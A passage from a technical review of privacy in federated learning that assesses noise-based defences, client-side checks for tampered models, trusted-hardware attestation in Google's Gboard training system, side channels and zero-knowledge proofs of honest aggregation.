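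TIGER is a similar case for text, since it works on gradients too imprecise for *DAGER*. An operator whose defence has no guarantee must retest that defence whenever a better attack appears. Retesting may come too late, because a server that kept old updates can run the new attack on them. Differential privacy avoids this problem. Bun and Steinke prove that no later processing of the output can increase ρ, so the limit also covers future attacks. For the same reason, a client can quantise or prune an update after adding the noise without weakening the guarantee.

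But noise gives a useful privacy guarantee only if there is enough of it. If σ in the table is relative to the clipping limit, as in Ren and Zhang's theory, a client that sends one record's gradient with σ = 0.004 has a ρ of 31,250 after a single step. That ρ is far too large for a useful guarantee, although the noise does make some attacks harder.

### Two defences from 2026

NODE, Ren and Zhang's own defence, adds random noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the cosine between the true gradient and the one the client sends is always the same. At a cosine of 0.2, the noise is about 4.9 times as long as the gradient, but the update still points partly in the right direction, which is why the model loses so little accuracy.

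Ren and Zhang argue that NODE has the same privacy budget as ordinary Gaussian noise, provided that no record's gradient is longer than a fixed multiple of the average gradient. This can't be right, because the fixed cosine reveals the record. Suppose a client trains on one record and the server has a shortlist of candidates. The server can compute each candidate's gradient and pick the one whose cosine with the update is exactly 0.2, which a wrong candidate would match only by chance. NODE may work well against the five attacks in the tests, but none of them was designed to exploit the fixed cosine, and NODE doesn't provide differential privacy.

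Guo, Huang and colleagues propose HyperFL++, in which each client has a hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another network from a private list of numbers. The client sends only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps the private list and the final layer of its model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 71.8% with 20 clients and fell from 76.2% to 74.8% with 100. The 2020 search scored 8.3 decibels against HyperFL++ and 16.2 against ordinary FedAvg.

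The evidence for its privacy is much weaker than for its accuracy. The privacy test used only that one attack, on 50 images from each of two datasets. Guo, Huang and colleagues argue that a server can't invert the update because it lacks the client's final layer, but a stronger attack could try to estimate this layer along with the data. Without the compression that HyperFL++ uses, the gradient of the hypernetwork's last layer after one step would consist of multiples of the gradient that the method is meant to hide. The compression mixes these multiples, which probably makes an attack harder but doesn't guarantee that it would fail.

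## Checking the received model before training on it

A client can also protect itself by refusing to train on a model that looks wrong. It can check, in this order, that the model has the agreed architecture, that its weights look like those of a trained network, that no single record dominates the gradient, and that other clients received the same model. Some of these checks require computing gradients, but the server learns nothing from them until the client sends an update.

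The checks are aimed at malicious servers. A model that passes every check can still leak data to the passive attacks described earlier.

### Architecture

Client software often builds the network from its own code and then copies in the server's parameters, matching them by name. Wang and Li noted that common libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow reject or ignore parameters for an inserted layer, because they match nothing in the client's network. The attack then fails without any special check, either because an error stops training or because the client trains the ordinary network and its update contains no gradient for the inserted layer.

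A client that downloads the training program along with the model lacks this protection, so it needs to compare the layers, their sizes and their activation functions with a version it approved earlier. Activation functions are easy to overlook because many have no trained parameters. The comparison can't help if the approved architecture leaks client data, as with the trainable positional embeddings described earlier.

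### Weights

An attack that keeps the architecture has to change the weights, and many attacks leave patterns that ordinary training would almost never produce, such as convolutional filters that pass a picture through unchanged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) tests for this in the first convolutional layer. For each filter, the test ignores the signs and divides the largest weight by the sum of the others. A filter with one weight of 0.3 and eight of 0.2 scores 0.3 / 1.6 = 0.19. A filter that only copies a pixel has a single non-zero weight, so its score is infinite. Eight honestly trained networks all scored below 0.3, but so did four networks altered by SEER, the researchers' own attack.

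Threshold attacks leave a different pattern, because they give all the neurons in a layer the same weights and vary only the biases. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, look for this in every fully connected layer. One of their measures is

R = rank(W) / min(n, d)

where W is the table of weights for n neurons with d inputs each. If 128 neurons with at least 128 inputs all have the same weights, the rank is 1 and R is 0.008. Their standard setting raises an alarm below 0.8. The rank also exposes neurons whose weights are multiples of each other. Other measures check how far apart the neurons' weights are, how varied the values are, and whether the biases are in perfect order or evenly spaced.

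Ten random biases have a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being in increasing order. However, the spacing test appears to flag any layer whose biases are all zero, which is common in untrained networks, so a client should allow for this in the first round.

These measures should also expose the attack in *No More Guessing*, which gives many neurons the same weights, although Carletti and colleagues didn't test it.

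### A dominant record in the gradient

Garov and colleagues also introduced the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR, which shows whether one record dominates a batch's gradient. Let gᵢ be record i's gradient for the weights of one layer, and ‖gᵢ‖ its length, or norm. The ratio for that layer is

maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ / (Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ − maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖)

The D-SNR is the highest ratio of the longest gradient's length to the total length of all the others, for any fully connected or convolutional layer.

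If four records have gradients of norm 1, the ratio is 1 / 3. If the norms are 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 10 / 0.3, or about 33, and one record contributes almost all of the batch's gradient. Wang and Li use 1 as the threshold for a malicious model. The ratio is always at least 1 for a batch of two, so this threshold makes sense only for larger batches.

D-SNR works well against attacks that amplify one target, and it is infinite for the original attack by Wen and colleagues. Garov and colleagues tried weaker versions of that attack on 100 batches of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures. The strongest rebuilt a picture from 77% of the batches, but from only 4% without triggering the D-SNR or filter check. No version rebuilt a picture undetected from more than 8% of the batches. When the server weakened the attack enough to avoid detection, the other records in the batch usually obscured the target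 again.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the server is malicious, since an overfitted model from an honest server can also produce one. Garov and colleagues consider an alarm desirable in that case too, because the record is exposed either way.

But Wang and Li found that the D-SNR misses threshold attacks. When they ran the 2022 attack by Fowl and colleagues on ResNet-18 with 128 bins, the ratio stayed close to zero in every layer they monitored. A threshold attack separates many records by sending them to different neurons, so no single record has to dominate. In a batch of 64 records with equally long gradients, the ratio would be only 1/63, or 0.016, even if the server could recover most of the records. The client therefore needs the weight checks as well.

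### Wang and Li's detector

Wang and Li propose a more general detector that tracks how the model changes during a short warm-up. The client takes five training steps on 128 randomly chosen records. After each step, it records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attacks usually target. These layers are the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer and, in transformers, the first and last attention layers. For up to three batch normalisation layers, it records the outputs instead.

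The detector compares each new value x with the earlier ones:

Z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier values. If a layer's average weight was 0.010, 0.012 and 0.014 after the first three steps, then μ is 0.012 and σ is 0.002. A fourth value of 0.020 scores 4. The client rejects the model if any score passes a threshold. The warm-up took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and would presumably take longer on a phone.

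Wang and Li report scores for only one attack and one honest model, and give no detection rate or false alarm rate. Under the attack by Wen and colleagues, the highest score for a ResNet-18 was about 98 billion, while an honestly trained ResNet-18 stayed below 4,000. The gap is large, but the D-SNR already catches this attack. Wang and Li report no score for SEER, although they included the batch normalisation layers specifically to detect attacks like it. They also don't state the threshold. Honest scores can probably reach the thousands because σ is computed from only a few values and may be close to zero. That would make it hard to choose a safe threshold.

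### Comparing the model with the client's last one

Carletti and colleagues provide much better evidence. In their method, each client keeps the model it trained the last time it took part and compares the new model with it on its own records. The method has two parts in addition to the weight checks:

- **Loss.** The client looks for a jump in the highest loss, in the 95th percentile, in the relative spread, or in the share of records with unusually high losses. If the old losses averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a loss above 1.1 counts as unusually high. At least two of the four signs must be present for an alarm.
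- **Gradients.** The client looks for a sharp fall in the average length of the records' gradients or in how much the lengths vary. An average below a tenth of its old value counts as a further sign. Two of the three signs raise an alarm.

They tested the checks on four attacks that keep the architecture. In two of them the attacker sets the weights by hand, and in the other two, SEER and Geminio, the attacker trains them. The checks caught every attack in all 22 configurations, each averaged over ten runs. The table shows the false alarm rates when clients had different kinds of data:

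| Attack | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold bins in existing layers (2025) | 0–33.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Paired neurons (2024) | 0–0.1% | 0–0.2% |
| SEER (2023) | 0–7.3% | 0.1–0.9% |
| Geminio (2025) | 0% | 0% |

The highest rates came mainly from the loss check. One likely reason is that the client compares the new shared model with one it has just trained on its own data, and the locally trained model fits that data better. With more cautious settings, the two worst rates fell from 33.9% and 24.3% to 4.1% and 3.7%, and the checks still detected nearly every attack.

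Even a false alarm rate of 4.1% can be high. If a server attacks a client in one round out of 200, the client would get about eight false alarms and one real one, so only about 11% of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 33.9%, the client would skip about 67 honest rounds.

Garov and colleagues argued that tracking the loss was unlikely to work, because a single client's loss is noisy even in honest training. The newer results show that tracking the loss can work, at least against these attacks on small images, though the noise may explain some of the false alarms. None of the attacks was designed to evade these checks. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that a future attacker would try to make the altered model behave like the previous one.

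The method also suits hospitals better than phones that join once. Its AUC was still about 0.99 or higher when only 30% of clients took part in each round. But a client joining for the first time has no earlier model to compare with the one it receives, so the researchers gave it a randomly initialised one. A trained model often has much smaller gradients than a random one, and the gradient check treats that difference as suspicious, so it could raise a false alarm. An assessor should therefore measure false alarms separately for first-time clients.

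The loss check added 1.4 seconds for ResNet-18 and 3.1 seconds for ResNet-34. The gradient check takes longer because it computes every record's gradient on both models.

### Comparing models with other clients

Clients can detect a server that sends them different models by comparing signed fingerprints of the models they receive, as Pasquini and colleagues suggest. In Carletti and colleagues' tests, the server sent the altered model only to its victims, so this comparison would have exposed every attack without the false alarms.

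*NOMAI* (2026) builds a similar check into a protocol that divides the work among committees and gives them the model only as secret shares. The committees subtract the first committee's weights from each of the others', multiply the differences by random numbers and add up the results. If every committee received the same weights, the total is zero. Suppose three committees receive 5, 7 and 3 for one weight. The differences are 2 and −2, which would add up to zero without the multipliers. With multipliers of 4 and 9, the total is 8 − 18 = −10, so the protocol stops. The calculation doesn't reveal the weights.

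Clients still need to inspect the model itself, because SEER can work even under secure aggregation when everyone receives the same altered model.

### Is a malicious server a realistic threat?

Like Du and colleagues, Wang and Li doubt that malicious servers are a serious threat in practice. They argue that an attack can't be both highly effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions.

Some attacks train the altered model to look normal. Wang and Li argue that these attacks require the network to use batch normalisation and clients to take only one local step.

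They are probably right that batch normalisation helps the attacker. They calculate that without it, the chance of singling out exactly one record falls from over 90% to about 37%. But a server that could expose a record in a third of all batches would still be dangerous, so they go too far in calling the attack ineffective. Many image networks also use batch normalisation still. An operator can replace it with layer or group normalisation, which Wang and Li say also works better when clients have different kinds of data.

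The evidence on local steps is less direct. Garov and colleagues found that SEER's success rate fell from 94% to 89% after three rounds of ordinary training and to 6% after five. This shows that training can overwrite the server's changes, but a malicious server could send a freshly altered model in every round. Wang and Li didn't test the attack on clients that take several local steps. The review by Fan and colleagues showed that single steps aren't rare.

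By contrast, Shi and colleagues call malicious servers realistic and "far more privacy-infringing" than honest-but-curious ones. Newer attacks, such as the one in *No More Guessing*, also leave the model's architecture unchanged, avoiding the most obvious sign of tampering. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi likewise propose malicious versions of their attack that alter only weights and biases, but they consider only clients that send a single gradient.

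*No More Guessing* assumes that clients don't check their models, but neither it nor Du and colleagues provide evidence of what clients in real systems do. Bouros and Liavas wrote more cautiously in November 2026 that these attacks "may be exposed if clients inspect or audit the model they receive".

The tests so far support Du and colleagues' claim that clients can detect known attacks. But an assessor should treat a malicious server as a limited threat only if the client's software runs the checks in every round and the server's operator can't turn them off. An operator that also writes the client's software could remove the checks in an update.

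### After an alarm

If the received model looks suspicious, the client should withhold its update for that round. Garov and colleagues note that the client may also skip later rounds. It should keep a copy of the model, since it will otherwise have little evidence of what the server sent.

In Carletti and colleagues' procedure, the client stops training and notifies the server. Notifying the server makes sense if an intruder altered the model without the operator's knowledge. But a malicious operator would only learn which attacks the client can detect. The client should therefore also report the alarm to someone independent of the operator, such as the other hospitals or an outside auditor.

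Comparing fingerprints with other clients helps explain the alarm. If the fingerprints differ when everyone should have the same model, the server may be targeting particular clients. If they match but only one client's check raises an alarm, that client may simply have unusual data. It should still withhold its update, because an attack may be designed to expose only certain kinds of records.

The loss and gradient checks use the client's data, so a server could learn a little about that data from whether the client refuses to send an update. The architecture and weight checks don't have this problem, which is a good reason to run them first.

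## Making the server prove what it ran

A client can inspect the model it receives, but it can't see what the server does with the data the client sends back. If the operator promises to add noise or delete updates, the client has to trust that promise. Special hardware can replace some of this trust with evidence of which program the server is running. Google now trains keyboard models on a system built around such hardware, and phones in this system no longer send model updates.

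### Trusted hardware, attestation and public logs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that whoever runs the machine can't read or change the program or its data. Recent AMD and Intel server processors can protect a whole virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) this way.

Remote attestation lets a client check which program is running inside a server's trusted execution environment (TEE). *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it starts, which would change if even one character of the software changed. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a built-in key, and certificates from the chip maker show that the key is genuine. The client compares the fingerprint with the one it expects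 and, if they match, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the expected program copied every upload to the operator's disk, it would still pass attestation. Someone therefore has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result's fingerprint is one that clients accept. A transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but not rewrite, contains the accepted fingerprints.

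Most logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, represents the whole list. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a certain program, the operator supplies about 20 hashes. The client combines them with the program's hash and checks that the result equals the root. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root.

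A dishonest operator could still show phones one list and auditors another (a split view), or show everyone an out-of-date list. Shiina and colleagues point out that detecting this takes someone other than the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. A log therefore adds little protection if nobody outside the company watches it.

### One upload through Google's system

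Eichner and colleagues published the original design in 2024. They wanted to prove to each phone's owner that only approved programs could process the phone's data, even if the operator was malicious and every other phone was fake. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Google uses for statistics. Daly and colleagues extended it to training in September 2026.

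Suppose Google wants to train a next-word model on text that people type on their phones. The data goes through five steps:

1. **Google publishes a policy.** The access policy contains the full text of the training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it. Google adds the policy to a transparency log. In Daly and colleagues' example, the program stops with an error if the privacy loss ρ would exceed 0.58.
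2. **The phone checks the encryption key.** The key comes from a key management service, which also runs in TEEs. The phone verifies that the log contains both the policy and the service's software, and that this software produced the key.
3. **The phone encrypts its training data and uploads it.** The encryption ties the data to the policy. The phone can then disconnect.
4. **The key service releases the decryption key.** It gives the key only to a TEE whose software matches the policy. That TEE can share the work with others after checking their software too.
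5. **The program releases noisy results.** It trains the model with differential privacy and gives the operator versions of the model. Anything else that leaves the TEE, such as saved progress, stays encrypted.

The phone only has to verify the key service's attestation, not that of every machine that will later handle its data. The training machines don't have to be running when the phone uploads.

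The key service also records which results the program has released. Without this record, an operator could repeat a round 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, which would reduce the noise to a tenth. Suppose the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. A new TEE can resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier round, because it would then release a second version of the round 200 model. Deleting the record wouldn't help the operator, because the service keeps it in the same database as the decryption keys, and restarting that database destroys both.

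Fake phones don't weaken the protection either, because the TEE adds all the noise itself.

### Raw data instead of updates

Phones in the new system upload their data and take no further part in training. They don't compute gradients, so the server has no gradients from them to invert, and it can't send them altered models to train. But if the hardware protection fails, an attacker gets the typed text directly, without having to reconstruct it.

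This design is no longer federated learning by the original definition, in which clients keep their raw data. In 2024, Google's researchers proposed a different definition, based on whether clients control which programs may use their data. A hospital that has promised patients that their records will never leave the building couldn't adopt this design without breaking its promise, even if the records left encrypted.

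Clients now have to trust the chip maker, the key service's code and whoever reads the logs, instead of the operator alone. Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold as long as either the hardware works as promised or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. This is an improvement because an attack requires two failures instead of one, assuming that the chip maker and the operator don't collude and that someone would notice a bad program in the log.

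### What Google gained

Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard:

| Measure | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices whose data was used (Japanese model) | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Privacy loss ρ (English model) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same loss as ε, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Training time (English model) | 2 months | 3 weeks |

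In the earlier system, a phone had to be available when the server formed a group and stay available until it finished its task. For the Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million never managed to complete one. Preparing an upload takes much less work, and the new system collected its 17.8 million uploads in about six days.

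Most of the privacy gain seems to come from better scheduling. Because all the data is collected in advance, the program can space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In one comparison, each round of training an English model used 6,500 phones, so 11.8 million uploads lasted about 1,800 rounds and the program used each phone at most three times in 5,000 rounds. The earlier system used some phones up to eight times, as little as 561 rounds apart. It would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to reach the same privacy loss as the new system did with 5.16.

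The privacy figures in the table come from a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best model from the new system had no clear effect on typing speed or on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Daly and colleagues don't give the figures behind this result, but a test of this size should have detected fairly small differences.

The table uses a very small δ because the data comes from more than ten million devices. According to the Gaussian noise formula in the section on noise, the best possible test for whether a particular phone took part would detect at most 12% of participants at the old ρ and 5% at the new one, with a false positive rate of 1%. The old figure also depended on Google honestly adding the noise.

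Eichner and colleagues expected the design to support training large language models, but so far Google has used it only for models with up to 10 million parameters. The Llama model in the test of paid recommendations was about 800 times larger. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need protected graphics processors (GPUs) and faster communication between machines.

### Leaks from the hardware

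A TEE hides the contents of memory, but the machine's operator can still observe which parts a program uses and when. This is a side channel. If a program counts words and keeps each word's counter in a different place, the pattern of memory use can reveal which words a person typed.

In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) measured such leaks on AMD's production hardware. One target was software that Google had used to find common items in data from many phones. Its behaviour depended on the data closely enough for a privacy attack to work. In another test, malicious code inside the protected machine deliberately signalled data to the operator at 497 kilobits, or about 20 pages of text, per second. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied similar leaks from Intel's hardware.

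AMD, Intel and Arm all exclude leaks through memory pages and processor caches from their threat models, so application developers have to prevent these leaks. Zhang and colleagues describe partial fixes, such as hiding the pattern of memory use or adding noise to it.

These tests didn't cover the training system. Training performs much the same arithmetic on every record, so it may reveal less than counting words does. However, a next-word model usually looks up each word in a table, so the place it reads depends on the word. An assessor should therefore ask for a side-channel test of the training program.

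Google's design also lets the operator load private code at run time to process each person's data. Daly and colleagues say this doesn't affect the privacy guarantee, apart from known limitations such as side channels. But the 497-kilobit test shows how serious that exception could be if the private code were malicious. Rejecting any policy that allows code auditors can't read is safer.

Attestation can fail too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that an attacker could forge attestation reports on the first generation of AMD processors with this type of protection. Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which is a significant gap when the operator owns the data centre.

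Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so their system for statistics also uses one-message secure aggregation to ensure that the TEE never holds a single person's unencrypted data. The training system lacks this second layer of protection.

### Expiry and auditing

Uploaded data is supposed to become unreadable when its key expires. If keys last 30 days and collection takes six, the program has 24 days to train on the earliest uploads. But the key service has no trusted clock, so it relies on the time the operator's machines report. Cheu and colleagues explain that a wrong time makes new keys look expired or not yet valid, so phones stop uploading. This deters an operator that still wants new data, but one that has finished collecting could presumably stop the clock to keep the old keys from expiring. The access policy would still restrict how it used the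 data.

A phone checks that the policy is in the log, but it can't check whether the policy protects users' data, so a program that added almost no noise would pass. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that a policy's author might be malicious or make a mistake, and rely on users or auditors to discover it. By then, the program may already have released the data. A mandatory delay between publishing a policy and using it would give auditors time to object.

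Daly and colleagues describe what outside auditors could check but don't report any audit. An assessor can start one by finding the policy that a test phone accepts in the log. The assessor can then compile the published code, compare its fingerprint with the one in the policy, and read the program to see how it clips contributions, adds noise and uses anything the operator loads at run time. The assessor should also find out who runs the log and who outside the company compares copies of it.

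### A small module that clients audit

In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) propose putting much less inside the TEE. Clients still train on their own devices and encrypt their updates so that only a small protected module can combine them. The module also adds noise and records which clients took part.

The main danger is that the server copies the module's saved state and runs the same round twice. Suppose the target's update is 5, the other clients are fake and send 0, and the noise for that round is 3. The first run gives 8. A second run with the same noise but without the target gives 3, so the server can subtract the two results to recover the target's update, 5.

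To prevent this, a random group of clients checks every round that the module is using the latest state. The module picks the group itself, so the server can't fill it with colluding clients. With 10 million clients, of which 10% are malicious and another 10% may drop out, 129 auditors per round reduce the chance of an undetected failure over 10,000 rounds to one in 100 million. The average client would perform about one audit every eight training runs of this length. For each audit, a client downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends a 64-byte reply.

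The trusted code is only about 700 lines, but that count excludes libraries and the code that adds up the updates. The method also needs a trusted directory that limits how many clients are malicious. The audits don't work if the operator can register unlimited fake phones.

The server still supplies the model that clients train. Clipping and noise limit what the server can learn about clients' data by altering this model, but nothing in the protocol stops it from poisoning the model or planting a backdoor.

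### Certifying the noise on older processors

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which a company trains on data it already holds and wants to prove to a regulator that it added the promised noise. Most older GPUs have no TEE, so the company computes gradients on ordinary GPUs. A TEE on the main processor adds the noise, updates the model and repeats a random selection of the GPUs' calculations to check them.

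If the TEE checks each step with probability p and the company cheats in m steps, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Checking 5% of steps would have a 92% chance of catching a company that cheats 50 times, but only a 23% chance of catching one that cheats five times. Ge and colleagues tested three ways to use false gradients to make the model more accurate, and found that cheating in fewer than 50 steps brought little benefit and no measurable increase in membership leakage. They don't claim this holds for every attack, and a backdoor might take fewer steps.

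The checks added 4.4–14.9% to training time on language models, while running everything inside the main processor's trusted execution environment made training 8 to 9.2 times slower. Ge and colleagues say that proving the same thing with cryptography alone can take more than 1,000 times as long, even for a model with 10 million parameters.

The certificate has limited value for a client worried about its server. The company can read all the training data, so the method protects people only from those who obtain the finished model. A company could also follow every step correctly while training on poisoned data.

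### Proving that the sum is honest

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, use cryptography to prove that the server added up the updates correctly. Each client publishes a commitment to its update w, which fixes the value without revealing it:

C(w) = gʷ · hˢ

Here g and h are public and s is a random secret. Multiplying commitments adds the values inside them. If three clients commit to 5, 7 and 9, the product is a commitment to 21. A server that leaves out the 7 gets 14, which doesn't match. The server sends a zero-knowledge proof that the total is correct, without revealing the updates to whoever checks it.

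zkFL does not protect against data theft, because the server receives every update unencrypted. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that extract client data to later work. Their method does stop the server from dropping or changing updates, and from editing the model between rounds, if each client checks that its own commitment is included and that the model it receives matches the proof. These checks would catch DABS, the attack that swaps part of the model every ten rounds. They would also catch the server that secretly fine-tunes the final model to recommend a clinic.

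For ResNet-50, which has about 24 million parameters, each proof took 55 minutes to produce and about half as long to check. Over 500 rounds, producing the proofs alone would take 19 days. Clients with smaller networks spent 10 to 45 minutes computing their commitments, which Wang and colleagues estimate are about twice as large as the update itself. A few hospitals might accept this for a short project, but it wouldn't work on phones.

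WillowFold, the secure aggregation protocol by Hafezi and colleagues, has far less overhead, with proofs of less than 60 kilobytes. However, its proof covers only the total of the clients' updates, so the server could still choose not to use that total in the model.

| Method | Data theft by the server | Ruining the model | Planting a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system (Daly) | Limits it, if the hardware holds and someone audits the policy | Shows which training program may run, but not which model the operator ships | Doesn't prevent it |
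| Audited module (Takagi and Hasegawa) | Limits it, if the hardware holds and most auditors are honest | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Certified noise (Ge) | Doesn't prevent it | Catches frequent false gradients, but not poisoned data | Untested |
| zkFL (Wang) | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents false sums | Prevents later edits, but not a backdoor in the starting model |
| WillowFold (Hafezi) | Hides single updates, but not their sum | Proves the sum, but not its use in the model | Doesn't prevent it |

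A proof of honest summing doesn't cover the model that training started from. A backdoor planted at the start can survive many rounds of honest training, even if every sum has a valid proof. The audited program could rule out this kind of backdoor by generating random starting parameters itself. A project that starts from a pretrained model would need evidence of how that model was trained and on what data. In either case, clients should check that the finished model's fingerprint matches that of the model the audited program produced, because the operator could otherwise substitute a different model after the last proof.
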